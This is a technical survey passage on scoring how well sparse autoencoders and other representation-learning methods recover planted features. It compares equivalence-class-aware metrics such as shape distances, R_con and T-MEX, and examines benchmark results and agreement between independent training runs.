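Write X for the planted dictionary, Y for the learned one and G for the set of admissible changes. The score tries every change in G on Y and keeps the smallest distance to X:

d(X, Y) = min over g in G of ‖X − gY‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. In *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) use this construction to compare the activations of two networks. They prove that it gives a proper distance if G is a group and every change in G preserves distances.

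The triangle inequality takes one line. Let g be the change that best fits Y to X, and h the change that best fits Z to Y. Then

d(X, Z) ≤ ‖X − ghZ‖ ≤ ‖X − gY‖ + ‖gY − ghZ‖ = ‖X − gY‖ + ‖Y − hZ‖ = d(X, Y) + d(Y, Z)

The first step holds because combining two admissible changes gives another admissible change. The second is the ordinary triangle inequality, and the equality after it holds because g preserves distances. Symmetry requires every admissible change to have an admissible inverse, because applying g⁻¹ to both terms turns ‖X − gY‖ into ‖g⁻¹X − Y‖.

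Rescaling does not preserve distances, so the proof fails if G includes it. Let x have length 1 along d1, let z have length 1 along d2, and let y have length 0.1 in the direction halfway between them. If the score may rescale its second argument, the distance is 0.71 from x to y and 0.07 from y to z, but 1 from x to z, which violates the triangle inequality. The distance also depends on the order of the arguments, since it is 0.71 from x to y but 0.07 from y to x. Letting the score rescale both arguments would be worse, because it could shrink any two vectors to zero and so make the distance between them zero.

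Williams and colleagues therefore remove scale before they minimise, by dividing each set of activations by its overall length. They treat invertible linear maps the same way, by first whitening the activations, which makes them uncorrelated and gives each one variance 1. Any two representations related by an invertible linear map then differ only by a rotation or reflection. A formula based on singular values gives the best rotation directly, and solving the assignment problem gives the best reordering.

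In the running example, the experimenter divides the learned partners of d1 and d2 each by its own length, and rescales the two learned features of the block by the same factor, chosen so that their squared lengths add up to 2. The experimenter then only has to search over the order of the features and the rotation or reflection of the block.

If G contained every reordering of the four features and every rotation of the last two, E would count as correct, because moving d1 and d2 to the last two places, rotating them by 45 degrees and moving them back produces E. To prevent this, the experimenter labels each learned feature with a block and lets G exchange only whole blocks of the same size. Methods don't return these labels, so the experimenter computes the distance for every possible labelling and uses the lowest.

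With this rule, A and B are at distance 0 from the planted basis and E is at distance 1.08. For both B and E, 1 − d²/8 equals the block score computed earlier from principal angles. The distance also reflects errors that principal angles do not. A dictionary of d1, d2, d3 and 2·d4 spans every block, but its distance is 0.45 because it stretches one axis of the block. Flipping the sign of d3 leaves the distance at 0 because the flip is a reflection of the block, while flipping d1 raises it to 2.

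If the dictionaries differ in size, the experimenter can pad the smaller one with zero vectors. The distance is then 1.26 for D and 1 for C. C's distance comes entirely from its second copy of d1. If the experimenter has declared copies harmless, they must combine parallel features before computing the distance, which reduces C's distance to 0.

### Comparing what the class cannot alter

Searching is unnecessary if the experimenter can find quantities that are the same for every member of the class, such as principal angles. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, apply this idea to the learned variables of deep generative models, which the data do not determine uniquely. They recover relationships between the variables, such as distances, angles and volumes, rather than the variables themselves. They prove that this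 works under very mild conditions and without additional labelled data.

A good score also needs quantities that change whenever a basis leaves the class, but distances over all the coefficients don't always change. For example, of the first two features, only d1 might fire at one data point, with coefficient 2, and only d2 at another, with coefficient 1. If the block coefficients agree, the points are √5 = 2.24 apart in both the planted basis and E, since E only rotates them. A score that compares these distances therefore accepts every rotation of the whole space. The experimenter has to compare distances block by block. This distinguishes E from the planted basis, because the two points are 2 apart along d1 alone but differ by only 0.71 in E's first activation.

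The Amari index, which gave 0 for A and B and 0.33 for E, has a different flaw: rescaling the learned features can change it, although reordering them cannot. If each of two learned activations equals its own planted coefficient plus a tenth of the other one, the index is 0.10. Multiplying the first activation by ten is harmless, but it raises the index to 0.30 because part of the formula compares entries that belong to different learned features. Rescaling every activation to variance 1 before computing the index removes the problem.

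### Predicting from the permitted features only

The third construction uses coefficients and suits classes that are hard to search. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien introduced it in 2022 as R_con, and *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2026) describes it more fully. Computing it takes three steps.

1. Match planted coefficients to learned activations one to one, exactly as for activation MCC.
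2. Write a mask, a table of zeros and ones whose row i marks the learned features that the class allows to contribute to planted coefficient i. Its own partner is always among them.
3. For each planted coefficient, fit a linear regression on the marked activations only. Take the correlation Rᵢ between the prediction and the true coefficient, and average over all the planted coefficients.

R_con = (1/m) · Σᵢ Rᵢ

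A mask that marks only the partner turns this into MCC, because a regression on one variable predicts exactly as well as that variable correlates. A mask that marks everything gives R, the score of an unrestricted linear regression. Adding a variable to a least-squares regression can't worsen its fit, since the regression can give the new variable a weight of zero. Therefore

0 ≤ MCC ≤ R_con ≤ R ≤ 1

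This ordering is guaranteed only if the experimenter fits and scores the regressions on the same data, because the extra variables can fit noise and lower the score on new data. It also applies to R, not R². If a learned activation correlates 0.8 with its planted coefficient and no other activation improves the prediction, MCC and R are both 0.8 but R² is 0.64. A paper can therefore correctly report an R² below its MCC, and the gap between the two does not measure mixing.

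In the running example, the mask allows d1 and d2 one partner each and lets d3 and d4 use both learned block features. As before, the table assumes that d1 and d2 each fire on 10% of data points with coefficient 1.

| Dictionary | Verdict from the generator | MCC | R_con with the block mask | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reordered, rescaled) | correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (block rotated) | correct | 0.854 | 1 | 1 |
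| C (d1 split) | depends on the purpose | 0.922 | 0.922 | 1 |
| D (d1 and d2 merged) | wrong | 0.677 | 0.677 | 0.854 |
| E (d1 and d2 rotated) | wrong | 0.854 | 0.854 | 1 |

Only the restricted score separates B from E. If the experimenter tolerates splits and marks both copies of d1 in d1's row of the mask, C's score rises to 1.

The version of MCC that first fits a linear map, which Pacchiardi and Dutta call weak MCC, belongs at the top of this ladder with R because it also gives E a perfect score.

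R_con accepts a slightly wider class than the running example's generator. A linear regression can undo a stretched axis inside the block or a flipped d1, so a basis with either error would still score 1. The regression weights show these errors once they are converted back to the original units. The weight for d1 should be positive, and the four weights inside the block should form a rotation or reflection matrix times one common factor.

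### Where the mask comes from

Lachapelle and colleagues derive the mask from a causal graph. Their generator produces hidden factors, some of which respond to recorded actions, and their method learns both the factors and a graph of which action affects which factor. An action that affects factor i but not factor j helps to separate i from j, so planted factor i may depend on the learned version of factor j only if every action that affects i also affects j.

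Suppose one action moves both factor 1 and factor 2, and another moves only factor 2. Planted factor 1 may then depend on both learned factors, but planted factor 2 may depend only on the learned factor matched to it. So a mask can allow dependence in one direction only, and need not divide the features into blocks.

Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien prove that the invertible matrices permitted by such a mask form a group. A mask written by hand may not have this property. If factor 1 may use factor 2, and factor 2 may use factor 3, then applying two permitted changes in a row can bring factor 3 into factor 1, so the mask must also allow factor 1 to use factor 3.

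### Graphs that permit only partial recovery

Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien tested the score on ten hidden factors that a random neural network turned into 20 observed numbers. They chose graphs that leave some factors mixed even for a perfect method. On one graph, in which factors affected each other over time, ordinary training gave an MCC of 0.61, an R_con of 0.70 and an R of 0.98, so the activations contained nearly all the information about the factors but mixed them far more than the graph allowed. When they limited the number of links in the learned graph to the true number, R_con and R both reached 1.00. MCC stayed clearly below R_con in all their runs with the limit, so MCC alone would have made a method that recovered everything the data determine look like a partial failure.

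The later study found the same pattern on four more datasets of this kind. With a suitable limit on links, R_con was nearly perfect, while MCC never came close to 1. The study also used random graphs, in which each of ten actions was linked to each of ten factors with a fixed probability. The table gives the results with the limit in place. The second column is the average number of planted–learned pairs that the mask permits. A value of 10 means that each factor is paired only with its counterpart, and 100 means that every pair is permitted.

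| Probability of a link | Permitted pairs | MCC | R_con | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.0 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 25.8 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 40% | 15.8 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 60% | 15.8 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 45.0 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The top and bottom rows show why all three numbers are worth reporting. With a link probability of 10%, R is only 0.70, so the activations lack information that no remixing could restore. Lachapelle and colleagues suspect that some factors were not affected by any action. With a probability of 90%, the activations contain the information, but R_con is still only 0.78. The mask permits some of the mixing, and the rest is a real failure. The learned graph was also wrong about 21% of the possible links, and limiting the number of links did not help, since R_con was 0.81 without the limit. The limit helped most in the middle of the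 range, raising R_con from 0.70 to 0.95 at a probability of 40%.

### Testing a stated measurement model

Correlated planted features inflate R_con for the same reason that they inflate MCC. T-MEX (test-based measurement exclusivity), a score that Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduce in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, avoids this by holding the other planted features fixed. It starts from a measurement model, a table of which planted features each learned feature or group should depend on. For each pair of a learned feature or group and a planted feature, a statistical test checks whether the two are still dependent once all the other planted features are known. T-MEX is the number of pairs for which the test result differs from the table, so lower is better.

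If the tests made no errors and the table came from the generator, B would score 0 because its block group depends only on d3 and d4. E would score 2 because each of its mixtures depends on one extra planted feature.

Real tests make errors. If each test raises a false alarm with probability α and detects a true dependence with probability β, a correct representation has an expected score of at most

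α · (pairs that should be unrelated) + (1 − β) · (pairs that should be related)

The running example has three groups and four planted features, so 8 of its 12 group-feature pairs should be unrelated. Testing those 8 pairs at α = 0.05 produces up to 0.4 false alarms on average. An SAE with 4,096 features on SynthSAEBench has 67 million pairs, so the same threshold could produce more than three million false alarms. Yao and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold when many tests share the same data.

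The score was tested on a simulation in which one learned variable was meant to measure one of three causally related factors. Each result is an average over 50 datasets of 4,096 points.

| Model | T-MEX | R² with the intended factor | R² with the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 and 0.80 |
| Insufficiently trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 and 0.87 |
| Well trained, then mixed with the other two | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 and 0.66 |

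The deliberately corrupted model still has an R² of 0.94 with the intended factor, but T-MEX detects both factors mixed into it. The good model has R² values of 0.75 and 0.80 with factors it was not meant to measure, because the factors are causally linked. Its T-MEX score is 0.12, close to the 0.1 the formula allows for two unrelated pairs.

Yao and colleagues overstate a weakness of MCC when they write that it equals 1 whenever two learned variables are linear mixtures of the same two factors. Dictionary E contains such mixtures and has an MCC of 0.854.

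T-MEX counts errors without measuring their size, so whether it counts a small leak depends on the amount of data. If a learned feature has a correlation of 0.01 with a planted one after accounting for the others, a standard test at the 5% level detects it about half the time with 38,000 data points and almost always with a million. Once detected, a leak this small adds as much to the score as an equal mixture of planted features.

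The score also fails when planted features determine each other. In the electrical circuit, any three of the four quantities fix the fourth, so it can't vary once the others are held constant, and no test can find a dependence. A perfect encoder of all four and an encoder that returned noise would both miss all four expected dependences and score 4, apart from false alarms. T-MEX is safest with features that are correlated but still vary separately.

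### Allowing for small errors

No trained model lands exactly inside an equivalence class. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, add a tolerance ε to the definition. A method nearly identifies the planted coefficients u up to a group H if, for every best-trained encoder f, some change h in H satisfies

‖h ∘ f − u‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for the largest error over the data, ignoring cases of probability zero. This is the minimum-distance construction with a cutoff. A limit on the average error would be more lenient. For example, the SAE that gave identical activations for a whole quarter of the circle had a low average error but would fail a strict limit on the largest error.

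A tolerance means little unless the equivalence class is also stated. Nelson and colleagues aligned independently trained copies of the same model and measured the average remaining error as a share of the width of the representation space. For two copies of the language model Pythia-160M, the error was 0.219 after the best reordering, 0.150 after the best rotation with rescaling, and 0.131 after the best linear map. With a tolerance of 0.16, these copies would agree up to rotation and rescaling but not up to reordering. For two copies of the image classifier ResNet-18, the corresponding errors were 0.382, 0.206 and 0.175.

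The experimenter should define the equivalence class exactly and apply the tolerance to the distance afterwards. Near-equivalence is not itself an equivalence relation, because small errors add up across a chain of nearly equivalent bases.

A tolerance also accepts small changes that fall outside the class. In the running example, a cutoff of 0.28 corresponds to four learned features that each have a cosine of 0.99 with their partner after the best alignment. A version of E with d1 and d2 turned by 10 degrees would pass at distance 0.25, while one with them turned by 20 degrees would fail at 0.49. Even so, the cutoff accepts a block turned by any angle, unlike a threshold on single cosines.

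### Can a wide enough class make any method succeed?

An equivalence class can be too wide. If it contains every invertible matrix, every basis of the space is correct, and a perfect score shows only that the method kept the information. An experimenter with a disappointing result could also widen the class until the score improved.

As a safeguard, the generator fixes the class before anyone trains a model. In the running example, an invertible change of basis has 16 free parameters. An admissible change has only four: a scale for d1, a scale for d2, and an angle and a scale for the block. Changes that use any of the other 12 degrees of freedom give an incorrect basis, and E uses one of them.

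How wide an equivalence class the score should allow also depends on what a paper claims. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, train an autoencoder on the differences between pairs of texts. They prove that it recovers the changes in the underlying concepts up to an invertible linear map, and that a sparsity constraint leaves only their order and scale undetermined. R would suit the first result, but the second needs MCC or an equally strict score. The second result also assumes that no two concepts always change together. Where that assumption fails, as it does for the block of d3 and d4, a block mask is the right compromise between the two scores.

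Reporting MCC, R_con and R together shows how the equivalence class affects the score. The mask doesn't change E's score, but it accounts for all of B's rise from 0.854 to 1, and readers can ask whether the generator justifies the mask.

### A procedure

1. Declare the class before training. Derive it from the generator's assumptions, add any change that the purpose makes harmless, and check that two permitted changes in a row are still permitted.
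2. Choose the construction. The minimum distance suits directions and can enforce signs and common scales. Unalterable quantities are quick to compute when a complete set is known. A masked regression suits coefficients, and T-MEX is an alternative when the planted features are correlated but none determines another.
3. State the rule for splits and merges, because no invertible change of basis covers them. Either combine the copies of a feature before scoring or count them as surplus, and give a planted feature without a partner a score of 0. Report the number of learned features used for each planted one.
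4. Choose the matching and fit the regressions on one sample, then compute the correlations on another, keeping their signs. Put a shuffled baseline through the same mask, since a wider mask gives chance more to work with.
5. Test the score before using it. Apply one admissible and one inadmissible change directly to the planted basis, with no training involved. In the running example, turning the block by a random angle should leave the score at 1, and turning d1 and d2 by 45 degrees should lower R_con to 0.854. Repeat the inadmissible turn at 20 degrees, where R_con should be 0.97, to learn how small a difference between two trained models could still be a real error.

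## Would another score change the verdicts on sparse autoencoders?

The best-known tests of SAEs on planted data score single directions or single activations. Their generators plant no blocks like d3 and d4, so the error in MMCS and MCC on dictionary B can't have affected the results. But some of these scores don't evaluate the encoder, and most weight rare and common features equally. They also don't account for planted features that fire only when a more general feature does.

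### Few features or few firings?

Korznikov and colleagues tested four kinds of SAE on their 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Besides TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, they trained JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a firing threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the data on their own. In the simpler setting, where every planted feature fires on 0.625% of data points, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three recovered almost none of them, while explaining about two thirds of the variance.

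No admissible change explains these failures. The coefficients are independent and positive, so the data determine every direction up to order and scale, and neither affects the best-match cosine. An admissible change would also reproduce the data exactly, whereas these SAEs leave about a third of the variance unexplained. Splitting doesn't explain the failures either, because each copy of a split feature would still point in the right direction. Merging could account for some of them. An equal mixture of two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, just below the 0.8 that Korznikov and colleagues required when they counted three recovered features for BatchTopK. A lower threshold might raise that count, but only by counting mixtures of independent features as recovered features, which the generator rules out.

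The TopK SAE's success is more open to doubt, because it concerns only directions. Suppose an SAE has learned every planted direction and its encoder measures how far a data point extends along each one. The roughly 20 firing features give readings of about 1 and the silent ones give readings around 0, but interference adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.5 to all of them. Because there are about 3,180 silent features, many get high readings by chance, and only about seven of the 20 largest readings would belong to firing features. Training might improve on this encoder, but a score based on activations, which the study doesn't report, could still be far below 99.9%.

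In the other setting, firing probabilities range from about three in a million to 6%, but the recovery rates, 43% for the TopK SAE and 7–9% for the others, count every feature equally. The most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% produce about 99%. If each SAE had recovered exactly the most common features, weighting by frequency would raise 8% to about 55% and 43% to about 99%. TopK would still rank first, but it would no longer be fair to say that SAEs recover few features.

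Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's advantage is an artefact of their simple generator, because the advantage disappeared on a real language model. On that model, they compared trained SAEs with baselines that hold part of the SAE at or near random values and train the rest. In the mildest version, every decoder direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The best baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on how well a language model could describe their features (0.87 against 0.90), detecting a concept from one feature (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

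These results show that the three tests can't settle whether the trained SAEs found correct features. The results don't settle it either, because nobody knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues also considered the objection that SAEs learn features collectively, with groups of directions spanning a meaningful subspace. They let a classifier use five learned features instead of one, and the best baselines still fell only 3.0–7.9% short of the trained SAEs. But five features picked from tens of thousands can predict a concept without spanning the subspace that represents it. Testing the objection properly would require planted blocks and a block score.

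### What hierarchy does to the benchmark's scores

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE on SynthSAEBench, each with 4,096 learned features, of which 15 to 45 were active on an average data point. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest direction MCC and the highest F1, which peaked at about 0.88, although they reconstructed the data poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before picking the next, reconstructed the data best but scored poorly on MCC and F1. With the same features squeezed into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed even more of the variance, but their MCC and F1 fell.

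The conclusion that good reconstruction does not imply recovery holds under both MCC, which depends on the decoder's directions, and F1, which depends on when the features fire. In a later panel of 35 SAEs of the same five kinds, MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Changing MCC's denominator from the 4,096 learned features to the 16,384 planted ones lowers this range to 0.14 to 0.20, but the ranking stays the same because every SAE's score is divided by four.

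The hierarchy is a bigger problem for MCC. Take "animal" (d1) and "dog" (d2) again, where d2 fires only when d1 does. Any data point with a dog can also be written as

a1·d1 + a2·d2 = (a1 − ½a2)·d1 + a2·(d2 + ½d1)

The right-hand side replaces "dog" with a direction tilted towards "animal". It uses the same number of active features, and no coefficient becomes negative unless a2 is more than twice a1. That should rarely happen in SynthSAEBench, because the strength of a child feature follows the strength of its parent. Sparsity and non-negativity therefore cannot rule out the tilted basis. To reject it, the experimenter also has to assume that "animal" fires as strongly for dogs as for other animals. The benchmark's generator satisfies that assumption, but nothing pushes an SAE towards a basis that satisfies it.

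The tilted direction has a cosine of 0.89 with d2. Of the 4,096 most common planted features in SynthSAEBench, all but 128 have a parent. An SAE that learned these 4,096 with this tilt, and fired on exactly the right points, would have an F1 of 1 but an MCC of 0.90. Part of the shortfall in MCC may therefore come from a change of basis that an experimenter could reasonably accept. R_con would allow the tilt if its mask let each parent use its descendants' activations, but that mask would also allow absorption. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't measure tilt, so Matryoshka SAEs might lead on MCC partly because they tilt less.

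Tilting doesn't explain an F1 of 0.88, because it leaves the firing pattern unchanged. The threshold might explain some of the shortfall. Classifiers trained with the correct labels reached an F1 of 0.974 on the same data, but each used the threshold that maximised its F1 on separate data. For the SAEs, any activation above zero counted as firing. Giving each learned feature its own threshold would make the comparison fairer and probably narrow the gap.

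The MCC ranking also changed when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the planted coefficients vary much more in strength. Standard SAEs, which penalize total activation, then had the highest MCC, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Two opposite rankings on the same data

Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four kinds of SAE on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka came last. With 100 active features, MMCS was 0.83 for TopK, 0.50 for JumpReLU, 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka. With 20 active features, Matryoshka was again last, at 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not test TopK, found Matryoshka ahead of both JumpReLU and BatchTopK.

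The switch from MCC to MMCS cannot be the whole reason. If the dictionaries had 4,096 features and MMCS averaged over all 16,384 planted ones, each learned feature would have to match four nearly perpendicular planted features, with a cosine of only about 0.5 to each, and TopK could not have reached 0.83. So either the average ran over the learned features or the dictionaries were much wider. In the first case, one-to-one matching could only have lowered the score, so a Matryoshka SAE with an MMCS of 0.38 would have had an MCC of at most 0.38, while every SAE in the panel had at least 0.56. In the second case, the two teams trained SAEs of different sizes.

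So the SAEs themselves must have differed. Dead features, which almost never fire, may be one cause. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found many of them in Matryoshka SAEs with few active features and changed the training to revive them. Scoring both sets of SAEs with both measures would show how much of the reversal remains.

### Planted features as a yardstick

Researchers judge SAEs for real language models by practical tests, many from the SAEBench suite. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin adapted three of these tests to SynthSAEBench and checked whether SAEs that did better on a test also recovered the planted features better.

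Sparse probing trains a classifier to detect a concept from a few learned features. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the learned features that matter most for one concept and checks whether classifiers for related concepts still work. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) removes the features tied to a misleading cue and checks whether a biased classifier improves. The table gives some of the rank correlations between test scores and recovery scores.

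| Test | Learned features used or removed | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one planted feature | 4 | +0.76 | +0.46 |
| Sparse probing, one planted feature | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Chanin accepts a test if it follows either MCC or F1. TPP with 500 features passes because it follows MCC, although SAEs that do better on it tend to have a lower F1. SCR with 500 features fails because it follows neither score.

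SCR also fails on an artificial SAE that Chanin included, whose directions and activations exactly copy 4,096 planted features. Any score that accepts the planted basis has to rank this SAE first, but SCR with ten features, the usual setting, ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The verdict against SCR therefore stands under any such score. TPP with 500 features has a similar problem that doesn't involve planted features, because its score fell as SAEs for a real language model were trained.

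Another of Chanin's controls is a trained SAE with its decoder directions shuffled, so that a feature might fire for dogs but add the direction for French. Direction MCC ignores both the order of the directions and the encoder, so it gives the shuffled SAE the same score as the intact one. A test that correctly gives the shuffled SAE a lower score then appears to disagree with the ground truth. On an SAE for a real model, the same kind of shuffle cut the score on a fact-editing test from 0.70 to 0.29 but left the sparse probing score at 0.86.

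Sparse probing does best overall, but it can't distinguish good SAEs from better ones. With 16 features, accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, while their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test uses equal numbers of points with and without the planted feature, which makes high accuracy easier to reach. If a feature fires on 1% of points, a detector that is right 99% of the time in both groups would produce as many false alarms as correct detections across all points.

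### Known concepts in language models

Mueller and colleagues worked with labelled sentences and real language models, so they knew the concepts but not how the models represent them. The SAEs had much lower MCCs than linear classifiers trained on the labels, except where two concepts almost always occurred together in the training data.

The SAEs scored better on DCI. Informativeness and disentanglement were high, and only completeness was low. Classifiers generally needed about ten learned features per concept before their accuracy levelled off. Such splitting is enough to produce a low MCC. Suppose a label is true of half the sentences, and each of ten features is active on a different tenth of that half. Each feature then correlates with the label at only 0.23, although their sum matches it perfectly. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the SAEs recover the concepts up to a linear change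 but not up to order and sign. The verdict that SAEs recover these concepts poorly might therefore change under a score that can match many features to one concept.

The high disentanglement is weaker evidence than it looks. Joshi and colleagues' deliberately mixed encoders scored about 0.80 on disentanglement when they had ten times as many learned features as factors, and these SAEs have thousands of features for four concepts. Scoring a randomly initialised SAE of the same width would show how much of the disentanglement comes from width alone.

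For each concept, Mueller and colleagues then raised the activation of the feature that correlated best with it and used classifiers to measure how all the concepts changed. They calculated selectivity as the change in the intended concept divided by the sum of the changes in the others. For standard SAEs on the small model Pythia-70M, average selectivity was about 0.3, so the side effects added up to roughly three times the intended effect. TopK SAEs did better, at 0.84 when concepts were weakly correlated in training and 0.53 when they were strongly correlated. This verdict does not depend on a recovery score, and no such score can replace the experiment, because raising the activation of a feature that detects one concept perfectly can still change several.

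### Agreement between training runs

Even without known features, researchers can train an SAE twice from different random starting points and compare the results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for several language models. They matched features one to one, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. For Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each shared 42% of them. For the larger Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30%.

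Using the best match instead of one-to-one matching left the shared fraction almost unchanged. This is partly because the squared cosines of one direction with two perpendicular ones add to at most 1, so two perpendicular features can hardly both have a cosine above 0.7 with the same partner. At this threshold, the matching rule matters only for features that resemble each other.

Other details of the score matter much more. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied three measures to the same SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits. The mean best cosine was 0.48, and 48% of features had a best cosine above 0.7, but only 1.7% counted as shared under Paulo and Belrose's definition. These SAEs could be called moderately consistent or almost completely inconsistent, depending on the measure.

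The shared fraction also depends on its denominator, the number of live features. On Pythia-70M, Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights, and the shared fraction of live features rose from under 2% to about 35%. With 40 active features per data point, the penalty also cut the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared features rose from fewer than 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary.

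Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should routinely report agreement between runs. They measure it by direction MCC between two learned dictionaries, a score they proposed in *Position* (2025). To check the score, they planted 16 features in eight dimensions and compared agreement between runs with recovery of the planted features. The two rose and fell together during training. TopK SAEs ended with a recovery MCC of 0.97 and standard SAEs with 0.63.

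The TopK result is convincing, but the standard SAEs may have scored close to chance. With absolute cosines, two unrelated sets of 16 random directions in eight dimensions score roughly 0.6. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* avoids this problem by comparing agreement with that of random dictionaries. For SAEs trained on a small network that does modular arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and ended at 2.44 times the random level. Some reported disagreement may therefore come from stopping training too early.

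Agreement and recovery diverged when Song and colleagues changed the dictionary size. With 160 learned features for 80 planted ones, recovery MCC was 0.95 but agreement was only 0.77. Agreement would also have been 0.77 if each run had found all 80 planted features exactly and the 80 surplus features had matched across runs at an average of 0.54, so low agreement can come from surplus features alone. With 80 learned features for 800 planted ones, recovery was 0.75 and agreement 0.60, but dividing by the number of planted features would lower recovery to 0.075.

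On activations from language models, Song and colleagues report an agreement of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs, while Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of features were shared. The use of different scores probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if the shared 42% matched perfectly, the remaining features would need an average cosine of 0.66 to bring the mean to 0.80, and Paulo and Belrose found that most of theirs matched poorly. They also found that standard SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs, whereas Song and colleagues found the opposite on planted data. We won't know which kind is more consistent until someone applies one score to both sets of SAEs.

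Two runs can agree perfectly and both be wrong about the planted features, for example if they absorb "dog" into "animal" in the same way. A shared starting point can also produce agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, which probably explains why an earlier study found that SAEs from neighbouring layers matched well.

Disagreement between two runs also doesn't show that either is wrong. Song and colleagues treat two dictionaries as equivalent only if they differ just in order, scale and sign, so a harmless rotation like dictionary B's counts as disagreement. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement they found to the many local optima of the training objective, but they also mention that SAEs may break up inherently multi-dimensional features in different ways. To tell these explanations apart, one would have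 to compare the unmatched features as subspaces, against the chance level for subspaces of that size. Neither study did this, so nobody knows how much of the unmatched 58% or 70% is a harmless change of axes.
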